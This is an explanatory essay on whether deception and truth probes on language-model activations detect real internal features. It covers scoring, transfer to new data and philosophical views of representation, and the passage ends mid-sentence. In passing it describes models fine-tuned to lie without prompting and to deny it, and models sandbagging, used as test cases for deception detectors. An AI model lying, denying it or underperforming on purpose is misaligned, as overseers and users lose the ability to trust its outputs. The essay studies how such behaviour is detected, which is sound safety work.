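# Does a probe that works on new data track a real feature of the model?

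## What is a concept probe, and what does its test score show?

A concept probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from the internal state of a neural network, usually a large language model. The concept may be whether a statement is true, whether the model is lying, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training the probe does not change the network. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method when researchers mostly used it to look for linguistic properties, and warned of its limits.

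Probes have since moved into commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on detecting cyber-offensive requests, and Google used this work in developing probes that now run in Gemini. Probes cost little to run because they reuse numbers the model already computes, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double the bill. But a deployed probe also runs on text its builders never collected. People disagree about what good results on such text would show, and the disagreement depends on details of how researchers build and score probes.

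### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and passes these vectors through many layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" gains information from "New", "Orleans" and "is". Then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next word, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability.

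An *activation* is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, write it as h with two indices, one for the token and one for the layer. It has d dimensions, where d is several thousand in current models. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Many probes use that activation, while others average the activations of all the tokens in an answer.

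### Building a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the concept of truth using simple true and false statements, built from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They ran each statement through a model and recorded the middle-layer activation at the final full stop. This gives a list of vectors x, each with a label y, 1 for true and 0 for false. The researcher fits a classifier to part of the list and keeps the rest for testing.

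The usual classifier is logistic regression, which gives an activation the score

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a single number, and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy over the training examples,

−Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ],

a sum that stays small when true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0, and that grows steeply with confident mistakes. The vector w is the probe's *direction*. Moving an activation along it raises the score, and moving at right angles to it changes nothing. To get a verdict, the user picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it.

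A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. Then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(x) = σ(θ·x).

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions for the same data. Marks and Tegmark imagine a model in which truth shifts activations in one direction and an unrelated property shifts them in another, not quite at right angles to the first. Logistic regression maximizes the gap between the classes, which tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from the other property. The difference of means avoids this tilt because a property equally common among true and false statements cancels in the subtraction. If the property is more common among true statements, it does not cancel, and θ points partly along it. The tilt is useful for test data that resemble the training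 data, and for such data Marks and Tegmark restore it by scoring with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. They found the two kinds of probe about equally accurate, though the difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

### Scoring a probe

The most common test score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Take six answers, with lies as the positive class:

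| Answer | Label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 0.9 |
| B | lie | 0.7 |
| C | honest | 0.6 |
| D | lie | 0.4 |
| E | honest | 0.3 |
| F | honest | 0.2 |

Three lies and three honest answers make nine pairs. The probe scores lies A and B above all three honest answers, and lie D above E and F but below C. It therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of 0.89. A probe that ranks at random gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1.0, and one that usually scores honest answers above lies gets less than 0.5.

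AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can make a probe look better than it is. If every score in the table fell by 0.35, as might happen on an unfamiliar kind of text, the AUROC would still be 0.89. But a user who flags everything above 0.5 would then catch only A, instead of both A and B.

For this reason, people who want to deploy a probe also report *recall at a fixed false-positive rate*. Recall is the share of lies that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. The user sets the threshold to keep the false-positive rate within some limit, often 1%, and measures recall at that threshold. With the six answers above and a limit of zero, the threshold must be 0.6, and recall is two in three. The limit has to be strict because lies may be rare. If a model gives a million answers and a hundred are lies, a probe with a 1% false-positive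 rate flags about ten thousand honest answers.

A probe's recall can depend heavily on how its threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their deception probe had a recall of 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt this probe in *Did you lie?*. The released code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, but the probe scored whole answers by averaging over their tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole answers, recall on the same role-play data fell to 73.2%.

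### Old data and new data

The easiest way to test a probe is to split one dataset at random. Bao and colleagues trained probes on 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the other 30%, using Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model (anyone can download it and record its activations). All four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. So the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training, rather than getting high scores from arbitrary vectors.

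A good test score doesn't show which property a probe detects. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability Llama-2-70B assigns to the wording. A probe that detected only probable wording would do well on a random split of those statements, since the correlation holds in both the training and test parts. When the statements are negated with the word "not", the correlation falls to −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probable wording is a *surface cue* here, meaning a property of wording, format or topic that correlates with the label in some data but is not the concept.

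A test on negated statements is therefore harder for a probe. It is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train the probe and the data used to test it. *Transfer* is the probe's performance on the new data without refitting. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

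A probe may work under one kind of data shift and fail under another. A change of topic is often a mild shift. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the other four.

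Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained probes on English or Hindi and tested them on Hinglish, the everyday mixture of the two. AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. The labels separate answers faithful to a source text from hallucinated ones, so the test measures detection of error more than of lying. The shift in language is also smaller than it looks, because Singh made the Hinglish questions by swapping English words into the Hindi ones. The Hindi-trained probes had therefore already been trained on Hindi versions of the same questions. The top score comes from a model that answered fewer than 1% of about 2,200 Hinglish questions faithfully, so it rests on about twenty faithful answers.

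Probes transfer less well to a new motive for lying than to a new topic. Ying and colleagues collected cases where the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and probes that had transferred well between topics scored about 0.55 on them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on other kinds. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. A probe trained on the sandbagging data scored 0.869, so the activations held usable information that the role-play probe missed.

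Safety researchers worry most about the shift from models that lie on request to models that deceive unprompted. In the closest tested case, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to lie without any instruction in the prompt. One such model answers as if the user is a woman but denies assuming this when asked. On these models, the median AUROC of a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill design, refitted for each model on prompted lies, fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The probe still scored the lie above the honest answer in about three out of four pairs, but at the fixed threshold it classified answers barely better than chance.

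Even this is a stand-in, since the models learned to lie from transcripts of a prompted model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. The label depends on what the model believes and intends, and different causes can produce the same output. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play. It may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened.

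### The decoder's dictum

Being able to decode a property from a system does not establish that the system represents it. Neuroscientists faced this problem some years before language models made it pressing. They train linear classifiers on brain scans to tell, for example, which of two patterns a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) identified a common inference in this work and named it the "decoder's dictum". It holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

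The dictum has a reasonable argument behind it, which its critics lay out before attacking it. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, some procedure must be able to extract it. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a downstream neuron can plausibly do something similar. So if a linear classifier can extract the information, it seems that the brain could too, and that the information is already there in usable form.

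Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Most cells in V5, a brain area specialised for motion, respond to its direction, while fewer than half the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore reverse their roles. Failure to decode can also mislead. Scans of one part of the macaque brain did not reveal whose face the animal was viewing, although recordings show that individual cells there encode it strongly.

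The form of the decoded information also doesn't establish the form of the code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. If a system stores six as the binary digits 1, 1, 0, the weighted sum 4 + 2 + 0 recovers the ordinary value, though nothing in the store is decimal.

Ritchie and colleagues think that requiring decoded information to predict behaviour would help save the dictum but not be enough, because a brain area can carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They propose using a psychological model to link the structure of the whole activation space to behaviour. Signal detection theory, for instance, predicts faster responses to stimuli farther from a person's decision boundary. Two studies found this pattern when they compared reaction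 times with distance from a classifier's boundary in brain activity. Ritchie and colleagues consider such results promising but don't call them proof of representation.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to language models. A brain scanner combines signals from many thousands of cells, whereas researchers can read every number in an open-weight network exactly and, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, change it and observe the effect on the output. But a linear classifier still uses any information that separates the labels, and more dimensions give it more to use. Most of Ying and colleagues' truth sets have about 1,200 statements each, in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling, even a random one. Testing on held-out statements reveals a fit to random labels, which doesn't carry over to new statements, but it can't reveal that a probe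 relies on a surface cue that matches the label throughout the dataset. If two concepts agree on every training example, training can't determine which of them the probe measures. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore treat accuracy as only one requirement for a belief-like representation, and also require that the model use the representation in producing its output.

A probe fitted and tested on one distribution has so far only been shown to be a classifier, whatever its builders call it. Success on a different distribution would at least show that it doesn't depend on cues that the shift breaks. A realist would also take that success as a sign that the network contains a variable for the concept and computes with it, while an instrumentalist would see only a longer record of useful predictions. What does success on new data show, beyond the fact that the classifier also worked there?

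## What would it mean for a probe's concept to be a real feature?

A realist and an instrumentalist may agree on every score a probe has received and still disagree about what is inside the network. Philosophers have long argued about beliefs in much the same way. People predict one another's behaviour very well by talking about what others believe and want. The dispute is over whether this success shows that brains contain beliefs, or only that talking about beliefs is a good way to predict people.

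### Strong realism, real patterns and instrumentalism

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are things in the head, like cells and viruses. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) calls this "industrial-strength Realism". On this view, people learn about reality from the pattern they notice in each other's behaviour only if the same pattern exists in a purer form among the structures of the brain, before noise such as slips and misperceptions blurs it.

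Strong realism about a probe's concept, such as deception, holds that the network computes a variable for that concept, that later layers use its value, and that the probe reads it with some error. A strong realist must believe that the variable has a location in the network and that changing it would change the output as one would expect for deception. Researchers should also be able, in principle, to trace the probe's mistakes to causes such as interference from another property.

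Dennett thinks a pattern can be real without any of this. He illustrates the point with six small pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives five black bars. It also added random noise, so little in one picture that the bars are almost perfect and so much in another that nobody can see them. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and then giving the exceptions may take fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if nobody has thought of it. When a fraction p of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(p) bits, where

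H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

That comes to 73 bits at 1% noise, 730 bits at 25%, and the full 900 bits at 50%, where using the bars saves no bits.

The same arithmetic applies to a probe. Suppose two people both have a network and a thousand of its answers, half of them lies, and one wants to send the other labels marking which are lies. Sending every label takes 1,000 bits. If both also have a probe that is right 90% of the time, the sender only needs to send corrections, which takes about 469 bits. But the probe has to be sent too. A direction with 8,192 weights takes 8,192 bits even at one bit per weight, so the probe saves bits overall only after about 15,400 labels. By this standard, one direction that works in twenty domains is much better than twenty directions that each work in one domain.

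The number of bits needed to send the probe depends on what the receiver already has. If the receiver has the training texts, the sender can send just their labels, about 1,200 bits for a typical truth dataset, and let the receiver refit the probe. Martínez and a co-author, working in Dennett's tradition, derive their criterion for real patterns from a measure that allows for this. The measure is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given some other information.

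A precise definition is not enough to make something real in Dennett's sense. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. Similarly, a probe fitted to random labels has a definite direction, but that does not make the direction a real feature of the model.

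Someone who takes this view of features believes that the probe's concept shortens the description of what the network does, but need not believe anything about how the network produces the pattern. Dennett made a second set of pictures to show how little we can learn from a pattern about the process that produced it. He scattered black dots around five centres, so that the black faded gradually into white. Then he repeatedly placed a small window on the picture at random and gave all the dots inside it the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although nothing in the process specified an edge. A linear probe could create a tidy variable in a similar way, because it adds up thousands of numbers. The network might contain only scattered traces of a role-play setting, an evasive phrase and a contradicted fact, and the probe's sum might still separate lies from honest answers.

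Dennett admits that someone looking closely can tell the two kinds of picture apart, because the second process sometimes puts an edge one dot to the left or right of where the program would have put it. He thinks it can be rational to ignore this. That is reasonable for someone who wants a compact summary of the picture, but less so for someone who relies on a lie detector in unfamiliar settings, where a slightly misplaced boundary may let a lie through.

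Dennett also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that there may be no deeper fact about which of two sets of beliefs a person really has. Two people might attribute different beliefs to the same woman, Ella, and both predict her behaviour well for years. Then one predicts that she will kill herself and the other that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett says, the second interpreter may treat the miss as noise, just as the first did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. He adds that an interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for instance if defending it takes ever more far-fetched stories. But if there may also be no deeper fact about what a network represents, two deception probes with equally good records could disagree about an important answer, and neither would be the one that reads the real feature.

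An instrumentalist asks for less than Dennett. The best-developed version of instrumentalism is constructive empiricism, a general view of science that Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). The Information Philosopher's *Bas van Fraassen* quotes him as saying that, for a scientific realist, accepting a theory involves believing it is true. Van Fraassen thinks it involves believing only that the theory is empirically adequate. His rough definition of this, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, is that what the theory says about observable things and events is true. Someone who accepted a deception probe in this way would believe that its classifications fit what people can observe, and would leave open whether the network has a variable for deception.

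What counts as observable is less clear in a network than in physics. Researchers can read every activation, so nothing is hidden in the way that an electron is. But they can't read off that a direction represents deception, and they can't always observe whether an answer was a lie, since that depends on what the model believed and intended. A strict instrumentalist should therefore claim only that the probe's outputs match the labels people have given.

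Van Fraassen's definition of empirical adequacy also covers observable events that nobody ever observes, so accepting a probe as empirically adequate means believing that it works on text nobody has tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the gap between "observable" and "observed" among the topics of debate about his view. A more cautious instrumentalist could endorse only the probe's record so far, but would then have no guidance about the next conversation.

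### Whether there is a variable, and whether it has the right name

Strong realism about a deception probe combines two claims, that the network has some variable there and that this variable is for deception. People often conflate them because of the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for a component of the model, such as a direction in activation space, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the *vehicle* of a representation and the property its *content*. Finding a vehicle doesn't establish its content. For example, an internal signal that responds to cats might represent cats or cat-shaped things.

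In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the true statements about cities usually also had more probable wording than the false ones. If a probe trained on these statements had actually found a variable for probable wording, the realist would be right that the probe reads something real, and wrong only in calling it truth. A language model would be expected to compute such a variable, because its training rewards good predictions of the next word. The probe would also transfer well to any new topic where the true statements had more probable wording.

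Conversely, a concept can describe what a network does without corresponding to any variable in it. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) considers how often this might happen. Smith distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, directions represent some or many of the features a network uses, and in the strong form, they represent all or nearly all of them. He thinks the weak form is well supported but the strong form is speculative, since finding many linear features doesn't show that the rest are linear. Someone who accepts only the weak form has no particular reason to expect a direction for deception.

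He separates both forms from a further assumption, *monosemanticity*, which is that each direction has a single meaning that a human can understand in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter is a real variable, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and only someone who understood the program could say what it was for. Networks may contain variables like this that no human concept would describe well.

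Lewis Smith also borrows an idea from an earlier essay by Dennett, that a system can represent something *tacitly*, through its dispositions, without storing it anywhere. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose a move because that move had the best average result in a deep search of possible continuations. In some sense the program represents the fact that the move is better, but the reasons may not be stored anywhere in it. A model might likewise deceive because of how it weighs possible answers, without any variable that marks an answer as deceptive. Strong realism about deception would then be false of that model, even though it did deceive. A probe might still detect the deception through something that accompanied it.

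Even when a network does have variables, there may be several good ways to list them. Researchers often look for features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Lewis Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes using six directions, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A large enough autoencoder might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination. By Dennett's standard, both lists describe real patterns, though the list of six is shorter. A strong realist would say that "red circle" is not a feature of this model.

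Williams and colleagues doubt that there is always one true list of a model's features. How many features an autoencoder finds, and how fine-grained they are, depends on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled way to decide between the results. They compare this to biology, where a cell and its ion channels belong to different levels of mechanism and neither level is more real. They suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Most realists could accept this, since it still requires a feature to play a causal role, but they would have to give up the idea that a successful probe has found the single correct feature.

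### Two sets of criteria

Some philosophers have tried to turn these questions into tests. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a system that performs a task, meaning a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
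- *Use:* the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation:* an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

An ordinary probe tests only for information. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The mutual information between them is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss L is never less than H(Z | h), so

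I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If half the answers are lies, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether an answer is a lie.

To test whether the model uses information about a property, one would remove that information from the activation, leave everything else alone, and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the model loses its information about singular and plural, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A switch to "was" would show that the intervention had disturbed something else.

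The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing only that representation from verb to noun should raise the probability the model assigns to "grammatical". She notes that misrepresentation can also happen when nothing malfunctions but the inputs have changed. This makes transfer scores harder to interpret. When a truth probe gives a false statement a high score, the probe may no longer track the variable, or it may be reading the variable correctly in a model that represents the statement as true.

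Harding also connects representation with generalisation. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, she requires the correlation between activation and property to hold for a single reason and not by coincidence, and she takes success on held-out inputs to show this. But success on inputs held out from the same task can only rule out coincidence. The probe could still be tracking a surface cue, such as how probable the wording is.

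Because the criteria are relative to a task, a direction could represent honesty when a model answers trivia questions but not when it writes code. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that task-relative criteria make claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion.

Herrmann and Levinstein also drop that criterion, because any representation of truth could assign a claim the wrong truth value. But they set more requirements overall, since they want to know when a representation is enough like a belief. *Accuracy* requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the truth. *Coherence* requires them to stay consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines sentences, so a model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe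 the dog is to the left of the cup. *Uniformity* requires the representation to be consistent across subjects. *Use* is close to Harding's criterion but harder to test, because true beliefs can help a model either inform people or deceive them. Researchers therefore can't predict how a changed belief should affect the output unless they know what the model is trying to do.

A probe can do well on accuracy and badly on coherence. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

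### Is uniformity a fact about the network?

Uniformity is the criterion closest to transfer. Herrmann and Levinstein require the same decoding scheme to work for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the properties of people. A network could have a single truth direction at a single layer for every sentence, or no direction that works consistently even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between these extremes, and think that the more uniform a representation is, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

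They apply the word "same" strictly. If a network stored truth along one dimension but reversed its direction for some subjects, they would count this as two schemes. A probe trained on one subject might then have an AUROC of 0.05 on another. It would separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed, so it would mislead a user who didn't know about the reversal. A realist could reasonably say that the network used one variable throughout and only the sign convention had changed.

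Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a *pragmatic* requirement, because it ensures that the representation is useful to the people studying the model. How uniform a network counts as depends on the methods available. Marks and Tegmark found, for example, that probes work better at later layers when sentences are logically more complicated. A method that always reads the same layer would find little uniformity. If researchers had a theory that predicted which layer to read for each new sentence, the same network could count as highly uniform without any change inside it.

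Transfer tests more than whether a probe is useful. Once a researcher has fixed a direction, a layer and a threshold, whether they work on a new subject is a fact about the network that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Whether a failure means that the network has no common representation does depend on the available tools. When a linear probe fails to transfer, there may be no common representation, or there may be one that a linear probe at that layer can't read. Success depends less on the choice of tool, because the researcher fixed the direction before seeing the new data.

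There must also be some limit on what counts as one scheme. Otherwise, a researcher could trivially achieve uniformity by training a separate probe for every subject, adding a rule for choosing between them, and calling the whole collection a single decoder. Herrmann and Levinstein's reasoning excludes this, since they want a method that shows where to look in subjects outside the training data. Dennett's criterion also counts against it, because every added subject lengthens the description of the collection, while a direction common to all subjects needs describing only once.

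### What the positions predict about new data

Strong realism about deception doesn't by itself predict that a particular probe will transfer, because the network might have the variable while the probe reads something else. If the probe does read the variable, the realist can predict that it will work wherever the network uses the variable, however unfamiliar the text. Probes trained separately on different kinds of deception should also find roughly the same direction, and changing activations along that direction should have similar effects everywhere.

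Someone who holds the real-patterns view expects the probe to work as far as the pattern extends. The view gives no reason to expect the pattern to end at any particular point, and it allows for a different pattern past wherever it does end. An instrumentalist extrapolates from the probe's past results, with more confidence where the new data resemble the old.

| Result on new data | Strong realist | Real-patterns view | Instrumentalist |
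|---|---|---|---|
| The probe works | The network uses the variable here too | The pattern extends this far | The probe has one more success |
| It fails, but a newly trained probe works | The old probe missed the variable, or there are two variables | There is a second pattern, or a more complicated single one | Use the new probe here |
| No probe works | The network doesn't compute the concept here, or not in a form that probes can read | Nobody has found a pattern here | Don't rely on probes here |

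All three views can be made to fit any of these results after the fact. For instance, Ying and colleagues' truth probes worked across topics but not when the model deferred to a supposed expert. A realist might conclude that the probes read a variable for the truth of statements rather than one for dishonesty. On the real-patterns view, the pattern the probes tracked did not extend to cases of deference. An instrumentalist would stop using the probes for that kind of lie.

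The positions differ more in what they justify expecting beforehand. Only realism itself gives a reason to expect the probe to succeed on text unlike any in the record, and many realists would add that such success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. An instrumentalist can make the same prediction, and can even predict the effects of changing activations, since those are observable too, but needs some other reason to do so. The realist's reason depends on how accurately the probe is labeled. Someone who has found a variable for probable wording and calls it truth will wrongly expect the probe to work on negated sentences.

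## Why can training data not settle which concept a probe measures?

Researchers usually name a probe after the labels in its training data. But the name "truth probe" is partly a guess if another property, such as being widely believed, matches truth on every training example.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to be good evidence that the next one will be green too. Goodman invented the colour word "grue" and defined it using a future date, say 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds examined so far are therefore grue as well as green. If this is evidence that the next ones will be grue, it is also evidence that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be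 blue.

David Hume argued two centuries before Goodman that past regularities don't by themselves justify predictions. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" remains even if we set Hume's doubts aside, because the past contains many regularities that lead to different predictions. Goodman called predicates like "green" *projectible*, meaning that their past instances support applying them to new cases, and asked what makes them projectible.

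Grue seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on the language. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, blue before 2030 and green from then on. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen from then on", so green would seem artificial to them.

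Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have relied on "green" in many past predictions and never on "grue", and he thought this history made "green" projectible. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls this a somewhat pessimistic conclusion, since the history might be an accident. Kahane (1965) argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that entrenchment fails as a solution. Philosophers of science are still proposing others. Scorzato (2025) offers one in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, and thinks that a real solution has to cover much more than the grue example.

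*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) restates the riddle for neural networks. Suppose a network has learned to tell photos of cats from dogs, and no training photo had a yellow pixel in the top left corner. One hypothesis is that the network identifies cats and dogs. Another is that it identifies them but swaps the labels when that pixel is yellow. Both fit the training data, and a network could represent either almost equally easily. Nobody expects the swap to happen, but the classic theorems of learning theory don't rule it out, because they only cover new data from the same distribution as the training data.

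Entrenchment doesn't help much with probes. "True" is far more entrenched than "true and widely believed", but the fitting procedure doesn't take account of how people have used these expressions. It finds a direction in the activations that separates the labelled examples. If the network encodes both properties, the direction it finds depends on how strongly the network encodes each.

### True, or true and widely believed

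"True" and "true and widely believed" give the same label to "Paris is the capital of France" and to most other statements that a researcher would put in a dataset. They differ on true statements that few people believe. A truth probe would be most useful on these statements, because the model might encode something that its users don't know.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists many other concepts that a probe might measure instead of truth, including "true and written in the style of Wikipedia", "true and easy to verify online", and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that measured any of these would have done very well on the paper's datasets.

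Researchers can rule out some alternative concepts by choosing statements carefully. For example, common misconceptions are widely believed but false, so they help distinguish a probe that measures truth from one that measures popular belief. But researchers can only use statements that they can label with confidence, which excludes most disputed claims, such as whether a higher minimum wage would raise unemployment. And people who label sincerely mark a statement as true only if they believe it, so no labelled dataset can separate truth from the labeller's opinion. Labels can also be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann found the claim that humans have five senses in one dataset of scientific facts, though it isn't clearly true. If a dataset labels many popular errors as true, a probe that measures common belief will score higher than one that measures truth.

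A probe can be fairly accurate even if it was trained without examples of its target concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a way to train such probes, which averaged 74% accuracy across 148 concepts, compared with 81% for standard probes. Much of a standard probe's accuracy could therefore come from properties that merely tend to accompany the concept.

The best-known failure of this kind is a drop in accuracy on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier team's truth probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, for LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The probes were trained on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and they correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about general scientific facts, depending on the layer. The training data contained few negations, and on negated facts such as "The earth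 doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained new probes on more data, including the original versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper gives a range of 40% to 60%, which covers both the earlier probes and the new ones.

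The first set of scores gives some idea of what the probes were measuring. If they had measured "true and contains no negation", they would have classified every negated statement as false and been right about half the time. If they had ignored the word "not", they would have been right only on the facts they had previously got wrong, and so scored about 18%. The actual scores fall between these two figures, as we would expect if the probes measured some mixture of properties.

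These results come from a model released in 2023, but Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements do transfer to negated ones in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is evidence against "true and contains no negation" as a description of those probes, though it doesn't test the other descriptions on the list.

Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested *contrast-consistent search*, a method that trains a probe p on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, without labels for which is true. It minimises the average of

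(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The probes met both conditions well, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to satisfy both conditions perfectly.

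Adding more conditions of this kind would not distinguish truth from every other concept. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P add up to 1. The concept "true and widely believed" is therefore as consistent as "true".

### One probe with two names

With ordinary statements, it is hard to know which competing concept a probe has picked up. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which the main competing concept is known in advance. The system prompt gives a language model a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so no letter always stands for the same value.

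| Speaker | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher has no examples of the model lying, and so fits a truth probe only on ally trials, where the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. A second researcher who wanted a probe for the prescribed answer would train on the same activations and labels and get the same weights, so the two probes would differ only in name.

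On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for one determines its AUROC for the other. Take a random rival trial with a true value of 1 and another with a true value of 0, and call the probe's scores on them s₁ and s₀. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC for truth is

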